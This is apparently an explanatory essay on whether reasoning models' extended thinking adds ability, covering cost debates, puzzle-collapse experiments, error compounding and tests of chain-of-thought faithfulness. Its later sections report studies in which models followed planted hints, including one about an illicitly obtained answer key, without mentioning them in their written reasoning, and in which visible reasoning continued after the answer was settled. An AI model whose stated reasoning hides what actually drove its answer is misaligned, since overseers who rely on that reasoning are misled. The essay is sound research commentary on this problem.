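When Artificial Analysis first tested GPT-6 Astra in September, the average cost of a task ranged from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at max. In long conversations, Anthropic also charges again, as input, for the earlier thinking that newer Claude models keep in context. More thinking also takes longer. At max, Astra takes more than three minutes to begin its answer, and Anthropic warns developers that thinking budgets above 32,000 tokens can make a request run into time limits.

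Ord argues that these costs account for most of the improvement that people credit to reasoning training. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its starting point. He first estimated how much better the new model was when both wrote answers of the same length, and attributed the rest of the gain to longer answers:

| Test | Gain at equal length, points | Further gain from longer answers, points | Share from longer answers |
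|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the hardest MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. A company pays for training once but pays for those tokens every time someone asks a question. Ord concludes that this way of improving a model gives it more time for a problem but does not make it more intelligent. He also estimates from OpenAI's published charts that matching the benefit of 100 times as much computation per answer takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He therefore expects the gains that require little training computation to run out soon.

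Ord's table is a good account of the computation used to achieve the gain, though it comes from a single model family. It is less convincing as an explanation of the gain. Ord himself says that the training taught the model to make use of chains 30 times as long, and without that training the extra tokens might have been wasted. A student who can work productively on a problem for an hour has an ability that one who gives up after two minutes lacks, even if they know the same mathematics.

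Epoch AI accepts much of the argument but disputes two parts of it. It considers the estimate for reinforcement learning unreliable, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the original chart and training methods have improved since. It also says more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of computation per answer, which would be new ability in the strictest sense. It cites many of METR's tasks as examples but gives no comparison.

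Its other objection is that the price of any ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total price fell only threefold, or about fivefold per year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that prices generally fall five- to tenfold per year. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

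*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds the same range for tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and attributes the falling prices to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. It also finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. So Ord is right that the newest results are expensive, and Epoch AI is right that their price falls afterwards. Claude Opus 5 illustrates both. It cost $2.03 per task at max effort, more than Claude Opus 4.8's $1.80, but according to Artificial Analysis (2026) it could beat the older model for less money at the two settings below max.

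The price of a given level of ability may have fallen less than it appears from benchmarks. Distillation is one source of cheap models, and Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere and to be more brittle overall. A cheap model that matches last year's score on FrontierMath may therefore do worse than last year's model on problems that aren't in any benchmark.

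## Puzzles with controlled difficulty

Puzzles let researchers find the point at which a model starts to fail. They can add one disc or one block at a time without changing the rules, and a simple program can check every move. They can also rename the pieces while keeping the logic the same, to see whether a model depends on familiar wording. Contest problems are much harder to control in these ways, and they also tend to end up in training data.

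### Four puzzles from Apple

The most widely discussed experiment of this kind came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a piece of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
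- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

Tower of Hanoi solutions get long quickly as discs are added. To move n discs, the player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

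Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and also compared DeepSeek-R1 to the ordinary assistant DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did clearly better. On large puzzles, all the models scored close to zero.

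The result for medium-sized puzzles is some of the better evidence that thinking adds ability. The researchers also gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens, so the models without thinking could make many more attempts. This was enough for them to match the thinking models on a standard mathematics test, but not on the medium-sized puzzles.

The paper became famous for its results on large puzzles. The researchers tested five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, and each one's accuracy fell to almost nothing beyond a certain puzzle size. The models thought at greater length as the puzzles grew, but began to think less near the size where their accuracy collapsed, even though most were far below their token limit. This decline in thinking was most pronounced in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

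For Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, the researchers then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. If the models had failed because they couldn't find a method, the instructions should have helped.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argues that the test was at fault. He estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for at most twelve discs. Fifteen discs would take about 328,000 tokens, more than twice what Claude Opus 5.5 can write in one response today. Some models' outputs gave a reason for stopping, and one read, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the programmer Simon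 Willison also thought that the models were running out of tokens.

The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the whole solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models misjudge how many tokens they have left and stop too soon. But stopping early would produce a correct but incomplete list, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models also make wrong moves, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight discs. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for Hanoi and never ran out, so the limit was not the main reason they failed.

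Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns had trouble from four discs on, and often moved the same discs back and forth without breaking a rule. Short requests remove the length problem, but they also make the model work out the plan again from the middle of the puzzle, which may be harder than continuing a plan it has already written.

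Lawsen's second objection is clearly right. Apple's River Crossing puzzles used a three-person boat when there were more than three pairs, and with a boat that size the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The models got zero on these unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped them, but they note that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four crossings.

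Not every reasoning model of the time failed this way. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the puzzle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs. It also solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. In that version, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings without separating any actor from their agent. Gemini had the most difficulty with five pairs and a boat for three, where the pairs have to split up and few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

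Blocks World had a similar problem. The researchers told models to find the shortest solution, but their checker accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly for every large puzzle, but a nearly optimal solution is easy to find. A model that followed the instructions was attempting a much harder task than the one the researchers graded.

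### Writing the program instead

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution for fifteen discs. Most of the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for a firm result, but the result is unsurprising because the program is only a few lines long and is a standard exercise in programming courses. It shows that the models know the method, though they may have remembered it rather than worked it out.

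Shojaee and colleagues reject this as an answer to their question. They compare it to a student wanting to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand, when the teacher already knows the answers and is testing the student's understanding. But their experiment doesn't separate understanding from execution as well as the comparison suggests. A student who can explain the method but slips on line 40 of 255 may still understand it. The Hanoi failures are good evidence that these models were unreliable at carrying out a known procedure, but weak evidence about whether they could devise one.

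In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismisses Lawsen's comment as an error-ridden joke written by an AI. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but anyone can check the points about token limits and impossible crossings. Marcus concludes from the Apple results that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms. He cites an experiment at Tufts University in which the best robot-control model based on a language model completed a three-block version of Hanoi 34% of the time, compared with 95% for a hybrid that included a conventional planner. Lawsen's remedy of having the model write a program supports Marcus to some extent, because it leaves the execution to a conventional algorithm, although the model still has to decide which program to write.

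### How small errors multiply

Success rates per step multiply, so even a very reliable model will eventually fail at a long enough task. If it gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent and never corrected, the number of steps H that it can complete with probability s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% per step, the model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, because ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69. At 99.9% it has an even chance of completing about 693. For Hanoi, multiplying the success rates of all the moves gives:

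| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Below 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 4% |

In the 99% column, success falls from 73% to 8% when the puzzle grows by three discs, even though each move is as easy as before. A sudden drop in success is therefore not a sign that the model has reached the limit of its reasoning.

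The failures don't quite fit a constant error rate, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve, whereas a constant rate would put the first error at about the same move in both. Random token choice doesn't fully explain the errors either. When Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always choose its most likely token, it still failed with eight discs, a size at which it had solved 18% of puzzles with the usual random choice.

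*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task designed to test only execution, so the model needs no plan or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. The model receives some of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "grape" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total after both is −18.

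The researchers first gave one word per turn to models that answered without thinking. Nearly all the models got the first word right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. If it had stayed 99% accurate on each turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. To find out why errors became more frequent, the researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the conversation contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong, even though they graded only whether it added the new number correctly to the previous total. Much larger models had the same weakness.

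With thinking turned on, models from the same family kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim for the right answer rather than continue the pattern in the text. They also suggest that the model works out each turn afresh because the software removes earlier thinking from the conversation. Removing earlier turns also helped the models without thinking, which supports the second explanation.

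The researchers then put all the words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 without thinking managed at most six words, while R1 handled over 100, so extended thinking clearly increased what models could do on this task. Other thinking models ranged from 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2,176 for GPT-5, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 432. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude's about one in 2,000.

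It is less clear how far the result applies to other tasks. A sum can be split into parts and added in any order, but each Hanoi move depends on the current position of the discs. Real tasks also offer many possible actions, and sometimes a chance to undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### Checking every step

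A harness can stop errors from multiplying by correcting each one before the next step builds on it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the system makes a separate model call for every step of the Tower of Hanoi. It samples answers to each step until one leads the others by a set number of votes, and discards responses that show warning signs of an error. It solved the puzzle with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

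A simple calculation shows why this works. If each vote is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the wrong answer wins with probability:

(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right 99% of the time and the winning move must lead by three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a million. A twenty-disc solution takes about a million moves, so it has about a 34% chance of being perfect. With a required lead of four, the chance rises to about 99%. The method depends on errors being independent, because voting cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time.

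Voting on complete answers is much less effective. When Sinha and colleagues tried it on their addition task, it barely increased the number of steps a model could complete. It can only work if some attempts get through every step without an error, and on a long task there may be none.

The million-step result is strong evidence that failure at eight or ten discs is not a permanent limit of language models. It is weaker evidence about their general intelligence, because people designed the harness and divided the work into steps. *LEAD* (2026), another test of step-by-step methods on Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, likewise put the best strategy in the prompt.

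### Newer models

Later models still fail suddenly on some puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested several 2025 models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checkers Jumping. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain difficulty, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

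Utsho and colleagues argue that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so a sudden drop points to pattern matching. The Hanoi table contradicts this, since a constant error rate also produces a sudden drop. The study lists parameter counts that the models' makers have not published, so its details call for some caution.

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on 21 logic puzzles, with five instances of each at four difficulty levels. The model solved every instance of Keen, a number grid with arithmetic clues, at the first three levels and none at the fourth. Its average output grew from about 14,000 tokens at the third level to 40,000 at the fourth. It also solved none of the hardest instances of Galaxies, which involves dividing a grid into symmetrical regions, but its average output shrank from about 21,000 tokens at the second level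 to 5,400 at the fourth. So a later model still writes less on some of the puzzles it can't solve.

Five instances are very few, and some results look odd. On Solo, a kind of Sudoku, GPT-5 solved none of the easy instances but four of the five hard ones, so something other than difficulty probably affected the scores.

There seem to be no public results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 on Apple's four puzzles. The puzzle sizes at which models' accuracy collapsed in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what the leading models can do in late 2026.

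### The same logic in different words

Researchers can also keep the difficulty fixed and change the wording. For GSM-Symbolic, published in 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned the school word problems of GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem, and it fell sharply when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't. In 2025, Gema and colleagues found that irrelevant details could still mislead the reasoning models they tested.

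PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, turns formal planning problems into ordinary language. One set of problems uses Blocks World, and a second, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the same rules but renames the objects and actions (*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, 2026). The model has to plan with actions called "attack", "succumb" and "overcome" instead of picking up and stacking blocks (examples from *AlgoPilot*, 2026). It can learn what these actions do only from their stated conditions and effects. The renaming would make no difference to a conventional planning program.

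Reasoning models did better on these tests but still had the same problem. Shojaee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Valmeekam's group in which o1 did much better than earlier models. According to *A knockout blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on that study, was perhaps the first to show that o1 had the kind of weakness Apple later reported.

Wording still mattered in an experiment from October 2026. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocks World problems without changing the shortest solutions. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer, but it more often wrote actions that were malformed or impossible in the current position.

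The drop shows the model relied partly on what the words usually mean. People would probably find the renamed version harder too, so this reliance doesn't rule out reasoning. At 40%, the model still solved many problems where the names gave it no help. A stricter test would measure whether more thinking closes the gap, since a model that works from the stated rules could first translate the strange names into familiar ones.

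### Models trained from scratch

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoided the problem of undisclosed training data by training small models from scratch in an artificial environment, so the researchers knew everything the models had seen. They then changed the task, the length of the problem or the format of the prompt. They called chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" because it worked on familiar problems but failed when the test moved away from the training data.

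*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to Apple's four puzzles, using small models trained on solutions. One model learned Blocks World well enough to solve 84% of puzzles with eight or nine blocks and 75% with ten, all larger than the puzzles it trained on. Hanoi went far worse, and the only validation puzzle the model solved had a single disc. So even for models this small, the outcome depended on the puzzle. Blocks World solutions repeat the same kind of move, while Hanoi requires the model to solve smaller versions of the puzzle inside the larger one.

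These experiments show that a model can produce correct steps on familiar problems without having learned a method that works beyond them. They can't show that this is true of large models, which have been trained on far more kinds of problem and may have learned more general methods. GPT-5's 2,176 additions suggest that a large model can learn such a method, since the words and numbers were chosen at random and the list was probably much longer than any similar exercise in its training data.

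## Whether the written reasoning does the work

A test score shows whether a model got the right answer, but not whether the reasoning it wrote beforehand produced that answer. If the written reasoning did not affect the answer, a better score after thinking would be weak evidence that the model had reached the answer by reasoning.

People often confuse three claims about the written reasoning. The first is that the extra tokens help whatever they contain, because they let the network do more computation. The second is that their content helps, because later passes use results that earlier passes wrote down. The third is that the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Extra tokens can help even when they are meaningless, and a model can rely on its written results while leaving out of the text what decided its answer.

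*State over Tokens* (2025) similarly distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry a calculation from one pass of the model to the next, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English by a person. The tokens could carry the calculation even if the English reading were misleading.

### Dots instead of steps

The simplest way to test whether the content of the reasoning matters is to remove it. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. The list 05, 75, 22, 13 qualifies because the digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10 in both positions, which counts as 0 when the carry is dropped. On long lists, the network did poorly when it had to answer immediately, even with five times as much training. It reached 100% accuracy when a row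 of dots was placed between the list and the answer.

The dots help because the network computes at each dot's position. One dot can add one pair of numbers, a later layer can look for a third number that completes the sum, and the answer position can check whether any dot found one. This works only because the network can handle all the pairs at the same time. Unlike a written result, a dot carries nothing from the last layer back to the first, so dots don't allow long sequential calculations. A transformer that uses them is still limited to TC0.

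The network also needed special training on solutions that the researchers had already split into parallel parts. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from dots.

Larger models have since picked up the ability without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, this raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2, another large open model, from 18% to 36%. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5, with its thinking suppressed, went from 31% to 46%. DeepSeek-V3 gained much less, from 21% to 24%, when it had to recall and add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Dots before the question didn't help.

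Brauer and colleagues tested whether the models used what they computed at the dots by copying the internal state at those positions from one system of equations to another with the same arithmetic but a different middle value. This changed the answer in about 35% of cases, but the model gave the other problem's exact answer in only 6%.

They also compared where the intermediate values appeared inside DeepSeek-V3. With dots, the values emerged in the same order of layers as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So dots seem to give a model more positions for the calculation it would attempt anyway, while written steps seem to let it do a different kind of calculation. Comparisons of thinking with direct answers would therefore be more informative if they included a third run with dots, to show how much of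 the gain comes from the extra positions alone.

### Search records from the wrong maze

Researchers can also keep the text but make it irrelevant. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. For each maze, the standard search algorithm A* produced a record of the squares it explored. Some models learned to write this record before the path, and others learned from records of a different maze. The table gives the percentage of new mazes each model solved.

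| Training data | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct search records and paths | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Records from other mazes and paths | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The irrelevant records helped about as much as the correct ones. They contained no intermediate results for the maze in question, so the improvement must have come from something else. The models may have benefited from extra room to compute. They may also have learned something about mazes in general, since even a mismatched record describes a real search.

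Reinforcement learning didn't make the records more accurate. A model trained on cave-like mazes with correct records went from solving 40.8% of corridor-style mazes (the kind in the first column) to solving 63.7% after reinforcement learning. But the share of its correct solutions that had a valid record fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. One illegal step makes a whole record invalid, even though the record could still be useful. Still, the model clearly wasn't solving more mazes by carrying out A* more faithfully.

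Multiplication gives a different result. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing all but the numbers and symbols from the written steps had little effect. When multiplying two five-digit numbers, storing each intermediate number in a single special token even worked slightly better than ordinary steps. The stored results therefore seem to have mattered, while the wording was dispensable. The networks that Li and colleagues trained on reorderings also needed their written rows.

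The maze experiment shows that text can help even when its content is irrelevant to the task. It does not show that content is irrelevant in general, because its models learned a single task on a grid of fixed size, where a large enough network may not need to store results in the text.

### Stopping a model before it finishes

When a model writes long reasoning, researchers can cut the text short and ask for an answer. If the answer is the same after the first paragraph as after the last, the text in between probably didn't decide it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models in 2023 and also inserted mistakes into the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found the text's influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks. The results of inserting mistakes are harder to interpret, because a model that ignores a mistake may not be using the text, or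 may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut short the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, at different points. At each point, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They made the model answer immediately, trained a small classifier to read the answer from its internal activity, and asked another language model to infer the answer from the text so far.

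On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, the first two methods could usually predict the answer from the beginning, long before the text revealed it. R1 often wrote paragraphs of apparent deliberation after its answer was effectively settled. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the classifier's improvement and that of the reader of the text as the reasoning went on. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with a gap of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

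These results fit the finding by Sprague and colleagues that written steps add little on knowledge questions. They also depend on the model, because a small model can need written steps that a large one does not. On the same MMLU questions that the full R1 settled early, the classifier did little better than chance on a distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters until the second half of its reasoning.

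Boppana and colleagues also looked at passages where a model backtracked or seemed to have a sudden insight. These occurred almost only in responses where the classifier's estimate of the answer shifted a lot. The evidence was mixed on whether the passages and the shifts coincided. So when a model writes "wait", its answer is often still unsettled, even if the word doesn't mark the exact point where the answer changes.

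### Measuring dependence and clarity

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the cutting test into a score called the causal importance of reasoning:

CIR = (1/T) × the sum, over k from 1 to T, of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of thinking tokens, and pₖ is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer when the researchers stop it after k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1.

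Suppose the researchers measure the probability of the eventual answer at each quarter of a chain's length. If it is 25% at the first three checks and 100% at the end, the score is about 0.41. If it is 95% at the first three checks, the score is about 0.02, because the rest of the text barely changed the probability.

Their other measure, the sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether the text is clear enough for someone else to follow. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if the second model gives the same answer both times.

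Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on each of 40 tasks. Accuracy improved, but the causal importance of the written reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. On a task that involved rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, the model got better at answering while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that left out the intermediate grids.

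They then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended up low, direct answers were about five points more accurate on average than answers after reasoning. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. This is the study's most useful result because it links the scores to ability. Where the answer depended on the reasoning or the reasoning was clear, writing it out seems to have helped the model learn something it did not learn from practicing direct answers. On the remaining tasks, reinforcement learning improved the answers, and the written reasoning was a by-product.

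The low scores came partly from the model's starting point. On eight tasks where both scores had fallen close to zero, the researchers first trained the model on 64 worked explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. After reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and with enough worked explanations, accuracy reached about 50% to 63% instead of 30%. The explanations also taught the model strategies, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model using its written reasoning more.

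Neither measure is a complete test of reasoning. If a model finds the answer early and uses the rest of its text to check it, it gets a low causal score, although the checking might have caught an error. Reasoning that doesn't repeat the numbers in the question can fail the sufficiency test even if the model used every line. The experiments also included only models with up to 7 billion parameters.

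### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Checking whether the text is truthful requires a different experiment, in which the researchers know what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that followed a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young reports.

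Young repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. In one, the answer was attributed to a Stanford professor, in another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and in a third to unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model gave the suggested answer only when the hint was present. This happened 10,276 times, and a judge model then read the reasoning in each case.

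The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was a stolen answer key and 35.5% when it was the model's supposed earlier answer. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

The overall rate depends heavily on the method; a different procedure for judging the same responses gave 82.6%. Young's rate for R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit. No single percentage therefore describes how truthful reasoning models are, but every model in the study sometimes followed a hint without acknowledging it.

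A model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that the rest of its written reasoning had no effect on the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that checking for mentions can also mislead in the other direction, since a model may repeat a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. A model might also start from a suggested answer and then test it with a real calculation.

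A broader reply is that hints are unusually easy to leave out of the text, because a model can copy a suggested letter without writing any steps. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing, the model has to write down its intermediate results. According to Brauer and colleagues, Scott Emmons and colleagues argue that models then have difficulty keeping the relevant reasoning out of the text. R1's behaviour on GPQA Diamond supports this reply, because its answer became predictable only as the text developed.

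The reply is convincing for results that later steps need, but the text may still omit some influences on the answer, and the English reading may be wrong. GPT-OSS still had a noticeable gap between its internal answer and its text on the harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't ensure that the text is complete.

### Steps that never reach the page

Models can also take intermediate steps inside a single pass. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studies Claude models with a tool that lists, for each layer, the words that the layer's activity makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lists for the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal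 pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the number did. This suggests that the model worked out the animal first and used it to find the number, rather than that the pattern for "spider" already contained the number 8.

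The patterns are also fairly flexible. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 similar swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. According to Anthropic, blocking these patterns left Claude able to write fluently and recall simple facts, but it lost its higher-order abilities.

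A direct answer can therefore involve real reasoning, so a model doesn't need extended thinking to combine facts. But only a few steps fit into one pass through the network. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 became the leading number about 71% of the way through the network, 42 replaced it about 8% further on, and 49 led only in the last layers. Research by Eden Biran and colleagues suggests that the first step can come too late in the network for the model to complete the second. Brauer and colleagues report that copying activity from a later layer back into an earlier one, as Biran's team did, corrected up to 66% of the two-step questions that a model had got wrong. Writing down an intermediate result similarly lets the earlier layers use it.

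The written reasoning is also at best an incomplete record. Even when a model needs its written results to reach its answer, it may take several small internal steps between one result and the next.

### Thinking length and human solving time

In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to produce longer thinking on problems that took people longer to solve. This is evidence that the models' thinking responds to some of what makes problems hard for people. Such a match would be unexpected if the length were arbitrary or depended only on the style of the training examples.

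The match can't show that models and people use the same method, because almost any procedure takes longer as the numbers grow, including counting on one's fingers and adding in columns. It also can't show that the written reasoning helps the model reach its answer, because a model might write more when it is unsure without benefiting from the extra text. Stronger evidence would come from limiting both the model's tokens and people's time, and checking whether accuracy falls on the same problems.

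*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects to any use of length as a measure of effort, and the maze experiments give this view some support. When a model solved the kind of maze it had trained on, the length of its search record closely tracked the length of the real A* search, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On an unfamiliar kind of maze, the correlation was 0.02. But the model solved none of the unfamiliar mazes, so the comparison mainly shows that length stops tracking difficulty when a model can't solve the problem. The maze data can't show whether length still tracks difficulty on unfamiliar problems that a model can solve.

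## Tests built from unfamiliar problems

Textbooks have covered the Tower of Hanoi for decades, so a model that solves it may only be remembering the method. Testing whether a model can find a method requires problems that nobody has published. Keeping the questions private stops a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still train it on similar questions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a simple way to do this. A model invents problems in the style of the public examples and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such problems, a private question can be of a kind the model has already trained on, with only the details changed.

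The foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs the ARC-AGI tests. Chollet published the first in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. Harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026.

### A small grid task

A task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. Here is an invented task on a much smaller grid, where 0 is an empty cell, 2 is red and 3 is green:

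| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, top row | 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 | 0 0 2 |
| Input, middle row | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 |
| Input, bottom row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Output, top row | 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 | ? |
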